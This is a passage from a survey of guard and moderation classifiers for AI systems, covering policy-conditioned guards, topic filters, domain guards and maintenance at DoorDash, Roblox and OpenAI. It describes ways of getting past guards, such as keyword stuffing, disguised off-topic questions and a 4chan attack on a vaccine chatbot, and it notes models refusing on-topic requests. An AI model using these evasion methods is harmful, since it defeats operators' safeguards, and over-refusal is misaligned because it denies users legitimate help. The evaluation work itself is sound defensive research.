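| Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard | 0.50–0.52 | 0–0.5% |
| LPG, with the rule as its policy | 0.535 | 1.0% |
| Llama 3.1, answering in one word | 0.507 | 0% |
| Llama 3.1, reasoning step by step | 0.849 | 74.4% |

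The last two rows come from the same model with the same rules and cases. The model did no better than chance when it had to answer immediately with one word, but it solved about three quarters of the groups when the prompt asked it to reason in writing first. The researchers tested written reasoning with one prompt on only 40 groups, so few that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 59% to 85%. It also used far more computation than the one-word version. The result shows that the task can be solved, but not that solving it requires written reasoning.

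These groups also test arithmetic that many content rules don't need. A guard that cannot compare $2,500 with a limit might still change its verdict when a policy switches from banning nudity to allowing it. The swap test on LPG used the same numerical rules, so it has the same limitation. A crossed test with ordinary moderation rules would show how far rule blindness extends beyond deadlines and amounts.

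### Whether the reasoning matches the verdict

Even if written reasoning helps a guard apply a rule, it can contradict the guard's verdict, so reading it can't fully replace running tests. In *ConsisGuard*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) studied how often the two disagree. They found two kinds of error in a guard trained on ordinary examples of reasoning: "under-enforcement", where the reasoning identifies a harmful request but the verdict is "safe", and "over-enforcement", where the reasoning identifies no harm but the verdict is "unsafe".

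They measure agreement with two scores from an evaluator model. One is for whether the reasoning applies the policy correctly, and the other for whether the verdict follows from the reasoning. A weighted average combines them:

consistency = λ × (policy applied correctly) + (1 − λ) × (verdict follows)

To train their own guards, Wang and colleagues gave a teacher model the policy, a text and the correct verdict, and had it write the reasoning that connects them. They kept only examples with high consistency. A second stage adjusted each guard's internal activity so that the parts active in reasoning and the parts active in deciding stayed related as they are in consistent examples. For the larger of the two guards, which has 7 billion parameters, average consistency on users' messages rose from 8.0 to 9.4 and F1 from 0.70 to 0.82. Most of the gain in F1 came from the first stage, since leaving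 out the second lowered F1 by only about half a percentage point.

This is an improvement for people who read the guard's explanations, because an explanation that contradicts its verdict is useless. However, the study does not test for rule blindness, since it never removed or replaced a rule. The teacher was also given the verdict before it wrote the reasoning, so the guard learned from justifications written after the fact. LPG showed that a guard can name the right rule, give the matching verdict, and keep that verdict when the rule is reversed. Another training method in the same study as ConsisGuard had a higher consistency score, 9.65 against 9.36, but a slightly lower F1, so a higher consistency score does not always mean better verdicts.

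### Training on policies that change

The more direct remedy is to train a guard on examples in which only the policy differs. The best evidence comes from image guards. In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) built SafeEditBench, a benchmark that changes both the content and the rule. They used an image editor to alter only the offending detail in unsafe images, for instance by turning a weapon into a camera, and had people label 62 pairs of original and edited images under five policies. The most permissive policy makes none of the images unsafe, while the strictest makes 59% of them unsafe and forbids even a couple embracing, so a guard that relies on common sense will fail under both.

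Existing guards did much worse on policies that were not in their training data, and some also lost part of their general ability to follow instructions. Piao and colleagues attribute this to training on correct answers under a single policy. They first train their alternative, SafeGuard-VL, to describe unsafe details without judging them. They then use reinforcement learning to reward verdicts that are correct under the policy in the prompt.

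*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 2,000 questions about 265 images. Each image appears with seven or eight different policies on average, and nearly all of the images are allowed under some and blocked under others. To label the images for each policy, three models first list facts about each image, such as whether it shows a real weapon or a medical setting, and a majority vote settles disagreements. A written rule for each policy then turns the facts into "block" or "pass". Anyone can trace a label to a fact and a rule, although the guard that learns from these labels is an ordinary trained model.

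Song and colleagues report F1 and a stricter measure, the Policy Shift Score. For example, a photo of a wine bottle might be tested with two policies that block it and two that allow it. Pairing each blocking policy with each allowing policy gives four pairs, and the guard gets credit for a pair only if both verdicts are right. A guard that always blocks has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5, so its F1 is still 0.67, but its Policy Shift Score is 0. Tossing a coin for each verdict would score 25% on average.

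| | F1 | Policy Shift Score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 19.6 | 1.6 |
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 59.2 | 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, without guard training | 20.6 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 70.6 | 50.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 76.9 | 72.1 |

Every specialised guard that Song and colleagues tested, except their own, scored worse than a coin flip. These guards usually give an image the same verdict whatever the policy, so rule blindness also occurs with images and with rules that need no arithmetic.

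PolicyShiftGuard starts from the Qwen model in the third row. Its training includes pairs of prompts with the same image, one under a policy that blocks it and one under a policy that allows it. Besides rewarding correct answers, the training imposes a penalty if the guard's score for "block" is not clearly higher under the blocking policy:

penalty = max(0, m − [score under blocking policy − score under allowing policy])

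With a margin m of 0.5 and scores of 2.0 and 1.7, the penalty is 0.2, and it disappears once the scores are 0.5 apart. Comparing the scores within each pair matters more than adding the examples. Training the 7-billion-parameter guard on the same pairs without this penalty lowered its F1 from 72.9 to 59.2.

The benefit carried over to SafeEditBench, where Song and colleagues compared several guards on the average F1 for safe and unsafe images. The Qwen model without guard training scored 48.7. QwenGuard, which was trained conventionally, scored 32.8, and a version of SafeGuard-VL trained on the same data with reinforcement learning scored 45.6. PolicyShiftGuard scored 61.7. On this evidence, conventional guard training can make a model less responsive to policy, and reinforcement learning mostly avoids this.

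Written reasoning had mixed effects. It raised the Policy Shift Score of a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model with no guard training from 18.6 to 29.8, in line with Sadhu and colleagues' finding, but the model took 13 seconds per image instead of about a tenth of a second. When Song and colleagues trained their own guard to reason before answering, its F1 was 64.6, compared with 76.9 for the version that answers immediately. A guard can apparently learn to apply a changed policy without writing out its reasoning, provided its training contains the right comparisons.

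Half of the benchmark uses policies that PolicyShiftGuard was not trained on. On that half, it had a Policy Shift Score of 70.4, against 55.9 for Gemini, but only 69.9% of its individual verdicts were correct, against 78.3% for Gemini and 90% for people. An operator who writes a new policy for this guard can expect its verdicts to change when the policy changes, but about three in ten will still be wrong.

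## Case studies of topic boundaries in specialised domains

A topic boundary allows only certain subjects, whereas most of the policies discussed so far allow everything except a list of forbidden things. If the cooking website replaces "no questions about cars" with "only questions about cooking", it must also refuse questions about football, tax and chemistry, and nobody can list every subject that isn't cooking. Specialised assistants in medicine, finance and trade law often need such a boundary.

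Programs that use an explicit hierarchy usually refuse whatever they can't match to an entry. "My hatchback is due for a service" used to get through because nobody had entered "hatchback". The site now refuses it, even though the hierarchy has no entry about cars. But it also refuses "How do I spatchcock a chicken?" if nobody has entered "spatchcock". Unlike gaps in the hate speech vocabularies, which let hateful posts through, a gap in this hierarchy turns away people the site is meant to serve.

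Another approach is to add a class for everything else. *Taxonomy of Comprehensive Safety for Clinical Agents* (Seo, Lee and colleagues, 2025) divides messages to a Korean medical chatbot into 21 classes, one of which is "irrelevant request". The list is explicit, but a trained BERT model assigns the classes. After training on equal numbers of examples per class, one model correctly classified only 11 of 19 irrelevant requests and misclassified 3 as medical questions. Training on the classes' natural proportions, in which irrelevant requests and medical questions are the most common, reduced those 3 errors to 1, and doubling the data eliminated them.

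A classifier trained on both on-topic and off-topic examples has a harder problem, because its off-topic examples are a tiny sample of all possible off-topic messages. Triantafyllopoulos, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, built such classifiers for a chatbot about COVID-19 vaccines. One was about 94% accurate when the off-topic questions came from other ordinary subjects. The researchers then trained it on off-topic questions written by a language model and tested it on messages from a real attack by users of the forum 4chan. It still accepted 134 of 150 genuine questions but rejected only 48 of the 150 attack messages. GPT-4o, given instructions instead of training for the task, accepted 126 of the genuine questions and rejected 89 of the attack messages. Some of the misses may be labelling errors, since the attack included a few questions that the chatbot could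 answer.

People can also disguise an off-topic request. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) gave language models written instructions for 21 specialised roles, including what to answer and what to refuse. They asked the models exam questions from unrelated subjects, both plainly and reworded to look on topic. The largest Qwen-3 model accepted 99% of on-topic questions and refused 99% of the plain off-topic ones, but only 29% of the disguised ones. A Mistral model refused 76% of the disguised questions, but also refused more than a quarter of the on-topic ones. Newer models may do better, but a topic check needs testing both for accepting off-topic requests and for refusing on-topic ones.

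### The Japanese export-control study

Export controls restrict the sale abroad of goods and technology with military uses, such as certain lasers and satellites. Rzepka, Muraji and Obayashi tested two lightweight topic filters for a Japanese chatbot that answers questions about these rules in *Evaluating Lightweight Embedding Guardrails for Cost-Effective Misalignment Mitigation*. The filters run before the language model to stop people from using it for unrelated tasks at the operator's expense. The main threat was keyword stuffing, in which someone adds export-control terms to an unrelated question to get it accepted.

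Real inquiries are too sensitive to use as training data, so the researchers used 86 questions, such as "What kind of satellites are regulated?", from an expert who regularly advises academics. They added 86 off-topic questions from a Japanese safety test, which mixes dangerous requests with harmless ones like "What kind of disorder is ADHD?" An embedding model turned each question into a vector.

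The centroid filter averages the N on-topic vectors e₁ to e_N and refuses a new question q if its cosine similarity to the average is below a threshold T:

C = (e₁ + e₂ + … + e_N) / N

refuse q if cos(q, C) < T

The researchers set the threshold T to the value that gave the highest accuracy on the 172 training questions. The off-topic examples affect this threshold but not the centroid. The other filter, a support vector machine (SVM), uses both the on-topic and off-topic examples to find the straight boundary with the widest gap between the two groups.

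### A centroid decision in two dimensions

Suppose three on-topic questions have the vectors (5, 2), (4, 3) and (3, 4), and one off-topic question has (0, 5). The centroid of the on-topic vectors is (4, 3), which has a length of 5. The off-topic question scores (0×4 + 5×3) / (5×5) = 0.60, and the on-topic ones all score at least 0.96. Any threshold between 0.60 and 0.96 classifies all four training questions correctly, and the operator picks 0.90.

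Suppose someone adds export terms to the off-topic question. One embedding model might place the modified question at (3, 3), among the on-topic questions. It then scores 21 / (4.24×5), or about 0.99, and passes. Another model might place such a jumble of technical terms at (5, 0), beyond the on-topic questions. It then scores 20/25 = 0.80, and the filter refuses it. A threshold of 0.70, which fits the training questions equally well, would have let it pass.

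An SVM trained on the same four questions, with every vector scaled to length 1, refuses a question only if its second number is more than three times its first. It therefore accepts (3, 3) and (5, 0). Its only off-topic example was on one side of the on-topic questions, so it has no boundary on the other side. The centroid filter refuses any question whose vector points too far from the centroid in any direction, which suits a policy where off-topic questions could be about anything.

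### How the filters handled stuffed questions

Rzepka and colleagues took 6,582 terms from a 360-page booklet on export controls and put one to five of them, chosen at random, in front of each off-topic test question. The table shows the share of the 336 questions in the larger of two test sets that each filter refused.

| Embedding model | Centroid, 1 term | Centroid, 5 terms | SVM, 1 term | SVM, 5 terms |
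|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 98.5% | 100% | 98.2% | 51.5% |
| BGE-M3 | 71.4% | 28.6% | 97.0% | 70.2% |
| Multilingual E5 | 55.1% | 8.9% | 98.2% | 68.5% |
| Japanese BERT | 71.4% | 58.3% | 96.4% | 64.3% |
| Sentence-BERT | 78.0% | 19.6% | 89.3% | 56.6% |

With Gemma 2, the largest of the embedding models, the centroid was far more robust. Rzepka and colleagues describe it as a purity filter because, in their view, genuine export-control questions form a tight cluster, and adding random terms to a question dilutes its meaning and moves its vector away from that cluster, as at (5, 0) in the example. The same terms move the question across the SVM's boundary, because that boundary depends on the gap between two particular sets of examples.

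But with the other four models, the centroid refused fewer stuffed questions than the SVM at every number of terms. Extra terms mostly made the centroid less reliable, as at (3, 3). The robustness therefore comes from pairing the centroid with Gemma 2, and an operator can't expect it with another embedding model. Gemma 2 also took about ten times as long to run as Sentence-BERT.

More seriously, the study doesn't report how many on-topic questions the filters refused, so a filter that refused everything would look perfect. Choosing the threshold by training accuracy gives some protection against that, but new on-topic questions may score lower than the 86 that formed the centroid. If random technical terms do push a question away from the cluster, the filter might also refuse an engineer's genuine question that lists several components. Adding the same terms to on-topic questions would test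 this.

The researchers also translated 34 off-topic questions into English without adding any terms. Both filters refused all of them with Gemma 2, but with BGE-M3 the centroid filter refused 82% and the SVM 97%.

### What an auditor can learn from a centroid

A centroid is unusually easy to take apart for a learned check. Its score is a sum with one part for each on-topic example:

cos(q, C) = [(q·e₁) + (q·e₂) + … + (q·e_N)] / (N × |q| × |C|)

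Here q·e₁ is the sum of products used in cosine similarity, and the bars denote length. The question at (5, 0) scored 0.80, to which the three examples contributed 0.33, 0.27 and 0.20. An auditor can also delete an example and recompute the score. Without (5, 2), the centroid moves to (3.5, 3.5) and the score falls to 0.71. Together with the threshold and the nearest examples, these results show how close a verdict was and which examples it depended on.

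But the auditor still can't tell whether the verdict was right. If someone asks the chatbot about import duty on a laser and the question scores 0.91, it passes, but the 86 examples don't establish whether questions about duties are in scope. An average can also represent a scope badly. If the cooking site adds gardening, the centroid will lie between the two subjects and may be far from typical questions about either.

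Naming the directions in the embedding space helps only a little. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues reduced their vectors to the directions that best separated on-topic from off-topic questions. For some of these directions, they read the highest-scoring questions and described what those questions had in common. One direction clearly concerned who can have the vaccine. Another, which they labelled "Systemic Distrust & Irrelevant Queries", included among its top examples "How many vaccines are there?", which the chatbot should answer, and "Are some religions false?", which it should not.

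A written definition can separate requests that share a subject. Seo and colleagues contrast "What is metformin?", which a drug database can answer, with "Can I take metformin during pregnancy?", which also depends on the patient's history. The two questions would probably have similar embeddings. *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026) gives four rules that clinicians finalised for mental health chatbots. Under one of them, a reply may name or explain a medication but may not give a dose or instructions for taking it. An auditor can apply this rule to a new reply, and a doctor who thinks the rule is too strict can say which words to change.

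Even with a definition, a classifier needs a reliable way to decide which texts fit it. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) describes a guard that screens a chatbot's replies for individualised medical advice. Its prompt contains a detailed definition and many examples, and the developers tuned it on conversations that medical students had labelled.

### Harm within a specialised subject

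A request can be on topic and still be unacceptable. In finance, a "haircut" is a reduction in the value assigned to an asset to allow for risk. A request for ways to hide large haircuts is on topic for a bank's assistant, but it may be an attempt to mislead investors. The bank therefore needs a harm check as well as a topic check, and a general guard may not recognise the jargon.

In *ExpGuard*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a guard for finance, medicine and law. They collected 2,646 technical terms in these fields from Wikipedia and had GPT-4o write harmful requests around them. Three other language models labelled the results under 13 harm categories. The explicit term list shaped the training data, but the finished guard doesn't use it.

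*POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) started instead from more than 150 policy documents covering eight domains, including finance and law but not medicine. GPT-4o extracted over 1,000 rules and grouped them into more than 400 risk categories. Other language models wrote examples that break each rule and similar examples that comply. The table gives F1 scores multiplied by 100. The ExpGuard columns cover only users' requests.

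| | ExpGuard test: finance | ExpGuard test: medicine | ExpGuard test: law | Poly-Guard: finance | Poly-Guard: law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure Content Safety | 6.0 | 21.7 | 18.7 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 74.3 | 69.1 | 67.5 | 49.6 | 44.2 |
| WildGuard | 84.8 | 81.0 | 88.0 | 86.5 | 76.4 |
| Granite Guardian (3B) | not tested | not tested | not tested | 90.4 | 80.2 |
| ExpGuard | 94.1 | 91.2 | 94.6 | not tested | not tested |

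Azure's service missed nearly everything, and OpenAI's text moderation service scored 1 or less in every column. But the general guards Granite Guardian and WildGuard did fairly well, so not every general model fails on specialised subjects.

ExpGuard's lead is partly due to its domain data. Without that data, its overall F1 on requests fell from 93.3 to 85.3, close to WildGuard's 84.4. On AI responses, it fell only from 92.7 to 92.0, while WildGuard scored 77.4, so most of that lead must have another source. ExpGuard also had an advantage because the test set was built by much the same process as its training data. Domain experts, who were among the paper's authors, checked only the finance labels. They agreed closely with the language models, but this is weak support for the medical and legal labels. Some labels are open to dispute. One example labelled harmful asks how to make a "risk-free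 profit" from arbitrage betting, which Choi and colleagues acknowledge isn't always illegal.

Poly-Guard's categories make such disputes easier to resolve because each example comes from a rule in a published document. They also reveal weaknesses in the guards that broad categories hide. On rules drawn from Instagram's policies, the 19 guards had an average F1 of 0.715 for hate speech but only 0.273 for identity misrepresentation. The average score on these rules for Llama Guard, made by Instagram's owner Meta, rose from 0.294 in the first version to 0.605 in the fourth. But its hate speech score fell from 0.777 to 0.734 between the third and fourth versions.

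However, GPT-4o merged and reworded the rules, so an auditor should check them against the original documents. Many of the finance and law sources concern the misuse of AI in those professions, while a bank's own policy would cover other things. Most of the guards classified the examples by their own categories, so a low score may mean that a guard enforces a different policy, as with OpenAI's service on Facebook's rules.

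### Declared hierarchies and embeddings

There is only indirect evidence on whether a declared topic hierarchy sets a boundary better than embeddings do. The closest is *Effectiveness of Security Export Control Ontology*, in which two of the export-control researchers, Rzepka and Obayashi (2025), built an ontology of more than 7,000 nodes, with links such as "triisopropyl phosphite, belongs to category, chemical weapons". For each of 116 questions, a program used embeddings to find the nearest nodes, then added those nodes and their neighbours to a language model's prompt.

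The extra context helped the models choose the type of answer, such as "applicable" or "requires confirmation". GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 11% to 34%, and GPT-4's from 13% to 17%. But the context made the models worse at naming the relevant regulation categories, with GPT-3.5's F1 falling from 37 to 26 and GPT-4's from 43 to 41. These results are too limited to justify avoiding knowledge graphs, though the later study of filters cites them as a reason to do so. The experiment didn't test whether the ontology could separate on-topic from off-topic questions, and the embedding search may have picked unhelpful nodes.

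Customs classification is a more favourable case for hierarchies. Wang, Tan and Chen (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Hierarchical Search for Regulation-Driven Fine-Grained Classification*, use the example of a hybrid car with a 2.5-litre petrol engine that can charge from a wall socket. A similarity search may pick the code for cars with only a petrol engine, or the one for hybrids that can't be plugged in. The tariff's written conditions exclude both codes. Their system goes down the tariff's hierarchy one level at a time, using embeddings to shortlist branches and a language model to check each branch's conditions. It had the best average accuracy on all four datasets, with the largest gains where neighbouring categories differ by a small detail. But the system only decides where a product belongs in the tariff, and a topic check must also recognise questions that fall outside it.

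Embeddings can be too coarse to capture fine distinctions within a domain. In *OntoLearner* (2026), two terms from a biology ontology had a similarity of 0.86 although neither was a kind of the other. In *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, Shaheen and Mendelson (2026) trained a topic check on a language model's internal features, using only on-topic examples. With the smaller of their two models, the check's performance dropped sharply on a dataset with 150 narrowly defined kinds of request. They attribute the drop to features that were coarser than those divisions.

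Training can improve the detection of off-topic questions when the scope is in writing. *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* (Chua, Chan and Khoo, 2024), from Singapore's Government Technology Agency, compares ways of checking a question against a chatbot's written instructions. Plain cosine similarity between the two texts caught only 42% of off-topic questions. Two small models trained on pairs of instructions and questions caught 95% and 99%, with a precision of 0.99. GPT-4o wrote both the training and the test questions, so real users' questions may be harder to classify. Like policy-conditioned guards, these models take the written scope as input, so an auditor can compare each verdict with it.

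## Deployed systems: upkeep, drift and published evaluations

The tests described so far measure a classifier at one moment, but an operator has to run it for years. In that time, people invent new slang, the company adds products and the policy changes. The classifier gradually stops matching the texts it receives or the policy it is meant to enforce. Engineers call this drift. Correcting it takes work and can change verdicts that nobody meant to change, so an earlier audit may not describe the current classifier.

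### Nine versions of one classifier

The American food delivery company DoorDash launched its first chat filter in 2022, and it relied mainly on keyword matching, according to Customer Experience Dive. The company replaced it with a version that can flag hostile messages without matching particular words.

*SafeChat* (Pereira, 2025), an article on DoorDash's engineering blog, describes a moderation system with several layers. At first, every message went to a free moderation service, which cleared about 90% of them. A cheap language model checked the rest and passed the most suspicious to an expensive one. After several months, DoorDash had about 10 million data points, which it used to train its own small classifier. This classifier replaced the free service and the cheap model. It gives each message an "unsafe" score between 0 and 1, and Pereira's 2026 conference talk, *SafeChat*, gives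 the threshold as 0.5. Messages below the threshold go straight to the recipient, with some swear words censored. The expensive language model scores the others from 0 to 5 for profanity, threats and sexual content, and written rules determine the action for each set of scores.

In the 2025 article's example of such a rule, a courier may cancel an order if the customer's message scores at least 4 in two or more categories. An auditor can find a gap in this rule without looking at any messages. A threat in polite language could score 5 for threats and 0 in the other two categories, so the courier would not get the option to cancel. In the 2026 talk, a threat alone seems to be enough, a change DoorDash could have made by editing one line.

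The small classifier takes more work to repair. DoorDash had trained it nine times by the 2026 talk, most recently because abusive messages with abbreviations were getting through. The language model couldn't catch these messages, even if it could interpret the abbreviations, because the classifier had scored them as safe and not passed them on. Pereira had to find enough such messages and retrain the classifier. With a keyword list, the team could have added the abbreviations it knew about in minutes.

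The team also found that most complaints were about disrespect, which none of the three scores measured. It added disrespect to the categories that the language model scores, which required no retraining. But the new category affects only messages that reach the language model, so a condescending message that the classifier scores at 0.3 goes to the recipient without being scored for disrespect.

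This limit applies to any check with a cheap filter in front. If the filter passes on a share r₁ of the unsafe messages, and the language model catches a share r₂ of those, then:

recall of the whole system = r₁ × r₂

If the first classifier passes on 80% of unsafe messages (r₁ = 0.8) and the language model catches 90% of those (r₂ = 0.9), the system catches 72% of unsafe messages. Even a perfect language model would raise that only to 80%. An auditor who reads the language model's instructions and tests it alone will overestimate what the system covers. OpenAI also puts small classifiers in front of its reasoning model in some areas, so the same caution applies.

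DoorDash learned of both gaps from complaints, which the team had found to be a biased sample when it trained the first version. People rarely report mildly unpleasant messages, so the unsafe examples were all very bad and the classifier's scores were nearly all-or-nothing. For the next version, the team used a commercial moderation service to grade messages that fell between harmless and very bad. This gave smoother scores, but it probably also built some of that service's policy into DoorDash's classifier.

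Before a change goes live, staff can test it on old messages and mark each result right or wrong. Pereira recommends using about 1,000 examples, because reviewers who got more began to answer carelessly. If 2% of messages are unsafe, a random sample of 1,000 contains only about 20 unsafe ones. A change that made the classifier miss another tenth of those would produce only two more misses, which is easy to mistake for chance.

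Pereira reports that incidents of low and medium severity fell by roughly half after DoorDash introduced the system. This before-and-after comparison had no control group, so other changes may have contributed to the drop.

The figures on traffic are hard to reconcile. According to the talk, a small single-digit percentage of messages are unsafe and fewer than 10% go to the language model. According to the article, the classifier handles 99.8% of messages alone, which leaves 0.2% for the language model. If even 1% of messages are unsafe, a system that passes on only 0.2% must deliver at least four fifths of the unsafe ones. The two accounts probably use different definitions of "unsafe" or describe different periods. An outsider can't tell which, so can't work out how much abuse the classifier lets through.

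### The cost of each kind of repair

| Repair | Work involved | How to find the side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Add an entry to a word list | Minutes | Search old messages for the entry |
| Change a threshold or a rule about scores | Minutes | Recompute old verdicts from the stored scores |
| Edit the policy text that a model receives | Minutes | Run the model on old messages again |
| Retrain a classifier | Collect and label examples, then train | Run the new version on old messages |

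An operator who changes a word list or a rule about stored scores can list every old message whose verdict would change and know why. Suppose the cooking website adds the entry "service" to catch "My hatchback is due for a service". A search of old messages also finds "Which starters suit a buffet service?", which shows that the entry is too broad. Someone still has to read the results, and old messages can't show how people will use the word next year.

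Rerunning a model also shows which old verdicts change, but not why. The operator then has to guess from examples whether the change will affect other messages.

A correction that takes one line in a rule system can require many examples in a learned one. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes an attempt to correct a bias towards certain groups in the company's free moderation model. OpenAI filled templates such as "[subject] is selfish" with either the name of a group, which made the sentence hateful, or an object such as "black blanket", which made it harmless. Adding 69,000 of these sentences to the training data of an earlier version raised its AUPRC on hate from 0.417 to 0.551. OpenAI says the examples reduced the bias "to some degree". The equivalent written rule would count an insult as hate only if its target is a protected group, although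 a program would still need a way to recognise the target.

Policy text is much quicker to change. OpenAI often launches a product with strict policies for its internal reasoning model, Safety Reasoner, and adjusts them as it learns about the risks. An auditor who wants to explain an old verdict therefore needs dated copies of the policy, because the current text may differ from what the model received.

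A quick edit to a taxonomy is useful only if the guard applies the new wording. Roblox's guard receives a written taxonomy with each text it classifies, and Nandwana and colleagues say it can adapt to new categories without retraining. They also trained a version on public data alone, without the 173,831 examples that language models had generated using Roblox's policy. On a test of Roblox's categories, this version had an F1 of 20.3%, compared with 79.6% for the full guard. GPT-4o, a general model without guard training, scored 66.3%.

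Many of Roblox's categories are specific to its business, such as paid random items or sending users to other platforms. The smaller guard evidently couldn't apply them well from their descriptions, so when Roblox adds another such category, it may have to generate examples and retrain. The full guard transfers to some other schemes. It was not trained on ToxicChat, a collection of messages to a chatbot, but had the best F1 on it of the seven models compared.

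### Twenty-five categories or 996

Operators must also decide how finely to divide a policy, since they have to define, label and test each category. *SingGuard* (2026), from the AI Security Lab at the Chinese company Ant Group, describes a guard for text and images with much finer categories than Roblox's. *Opir* (Stepanov and Smechov, 2026) uses even finer categories in a family of small text classifiers that can check about 1,000 word pieces in under 30 milliseconds.

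| | Categories | What an operator can change without retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Roblox | 25 | The written taxonomy |
| SingGuard | 8 broad, 27 narrower, more than 80 specific | The written rules, including exceptions |
| Opir | 16 broad, 126 narrower, 854 specific | The list of labels to choose from |

Opir's total of 996 labels is higher than its number of specific harms because it also counts the two levels of broader labels above them. The total also includes 29 labels for benign content and 15 for uncertain cases. The benign labels cover content that mentions a dangerous subject without breaking a rule, such as replies to hate speech and advice on defending computers. SingGuard also has a broad category for benign content.

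Finer categories help an auditor locate a weakness. For instance, Opir has separate labels for instructions that an attacker hides in a web page, document, email, calendar entry, image or code repository for an AI system to obey. A company whose assistant reads email can test the email label by itself. A single score for "AI security" could be high even if the classifier missed every attack by email.

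DoorDash had a similar experience with images. The first commercial service it tried returned only broad categories and raised too many false alarms. Another service gave separate scores for many subcategories, so the team could adjust the threshold for each one, and most of the earlier false alarms disappeared. The second service also used a different model, so the finer categories may not fully explain the improvement.

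The main work of upkeep is labelling examples. Three policy experts labelled each item in Roblox's test set, and a label counted if two of them agreed. The set has 2,872 items, of which 892 are violations. Seven categories have five examples or fewer, and intellectual property has only one. Three of the 25 categories have none: religious content, promotional offers, and harmful behaviour off the platform. Anyone can find these gaps by comparing the taxonomy with the table of test examples, but they don't show in the overall F1 of 79.6%.

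If a check catches a share r of n test examples, the margin of error on that share is roughly:

±1.96 × √(r(1 − r) / n)

If a check catches 80% of its test examples, the margin of error on that figure is about 11 percentage points with 50 examples and about 35 with five. Fifty examples for each of Opir's 854 specific labels would come to 42,700 texts. If three experts read each one, they would make 128,100 judgements in total, and DoorDash's reviewers lost concentration after about 1,000.

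Narrower categories also seem harder to classify. OpenAI's document on its moderation model gives the AUPRC for 13 categories, seven of which are subcategories of the other six.

| Category | AUPRC | Subcategory | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 0.832 | with threats | 0.637 |
| Hate | 0.790 | with threats | 0.711 |
| Illicit advice | 0.747 | involving violence | 0.725 |
| Self-harm | 0.841 | stated intent | 0.826 |
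| Self-harm | 0.841 | instructions | 0.673 |
| Sexual content | 0.950 | involving minors | 0.872 |
| Violence | 0.875 | graphic | 0.822 |

Every subcategory has a lower AUPRC than its parent category. Some of the difference arises because subcategories are rarer, and a random ranking gets an AUPRC equal to the category's share of examples. Even so, an operator who wants to treat threats more severely than insults depends on the subcategory score, which is less reliable than the parent's.

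Categories can also overlap. The SingGuard researchers built a keyword list for 78 specific risks and found an overlap of 11.1% between them. Doxxing, or publishing someone's private details, fits several of these risks, so two careful annotators could give the same text about doxxing different labels and both be right.

SingGuard's training treats the category as less important than the verdict. Several language models labelled each text. If they disagreed on whether it was safe, the researchers discarded it, but if they disagreed only on the category, they set it aside as a hard case for further work. Against human labels, this method was more than 90% accurate, but that figure is for safe or unsafe, not for the category. During reinforcement learning, the guard's reward was:

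reward = 0.8 × (correct verdict) + 0.2 × (correct category)

A guard that flags a text under the wrong rule therefore still receives 80% of the reward. This makes sense for an operator who mostly wants to stop harmful content, but an auditor who needs to trace a verdict to a rule depends on the guard naming the right rule, which accounts for the other 20%.

The operator's settings then decide how much of the trace exists. In its slow mode, SingGuard goes through the rules one at a time and writes down whether each applies. Its fast mode gives only a verdict and a category. A hybrid mode saves computation by first calculating how confident the guard is in its verdict:

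confidence = P(chosen verdict) / (P(safe) + P(unsafe))

If the guard gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.72 and "safe" 0.08, its confidence is 0.72 / 0.80 = 0.90. With a threshold of 0.85, it outputs only "unsafe", with no category or reasoning. The hybrid mode therefore leaves auditors no rule to inspect when confidence exceeds the threshold, and some of those verdicts will be wrong.

The researchers also trained SingGuard on texts they had relabelled after widening or narrowing a rule or adding exceptions to it. This resembles the paired training that helped PolicyShiftGuard respond to new policies. When the rules changed, SingGuard's slow mode gave the right verdict 74% of the time, against 65% for a general model with the same number of parameters. About a quarter of its verdicts were still wrong, so an operator who edits a rule has to test the result, no matter how detailed the scheme's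 categories are.

### A policy that the model reads every time

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard classifies text using a policy that the operator supplies, not a fixed scheme. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) compares the model's 120-billion- and 20-billion-parameter versions with the company's internal Safety Reasoner and some general models. In the hardest test, each model received several policies at once, and a text counted as correct only if the model's verdicts matched the reference labels for all of them. The other two columns show F1 on public test sets.

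| | All policies correct | OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, without guard training | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b, without guard training | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

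The 46.3% counts a text as correct only if the model gets every policy right, so its accuracy on each policy can be much higher. If a model is right with probability p on each of k policies, and its mistakes are independent, it gets all of them right with probability pᵏ. A result of 46.3% would then mean about 86% accuracy per policy with five policies, or 93% with ten. OpenAI gives neither the number of policies nor the accuracy on each. The strict measure is still the relevant one for a platform with a long rulebook, and the larger model made at least one mistake on more than half of the texts.

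These models score almost the same on the public test sets, but the internal test shows a clear gain from guard training. Outsiders can't rerun the internal test, but they can download gpt-oss-safeguard and try it on their own policies, including reversed ones. This lets them test it more thoroughly than they can test most commercial services.

Flexible classifiers can be less accurate than dedicated ones, so OpenAI suggests training a dedicated classifier for more complex risks. Flexible classifiers also use more computing power. In some of the company's recent launches, safety reasoning took up to 16% of the total. To save time, OpenAI sometimes runs Safety Reasoner in the background while the user already sees the answer, and steps in if it finds a problem. An auditor of such a system should check how much of an unsafe answer people can read before it disappears.

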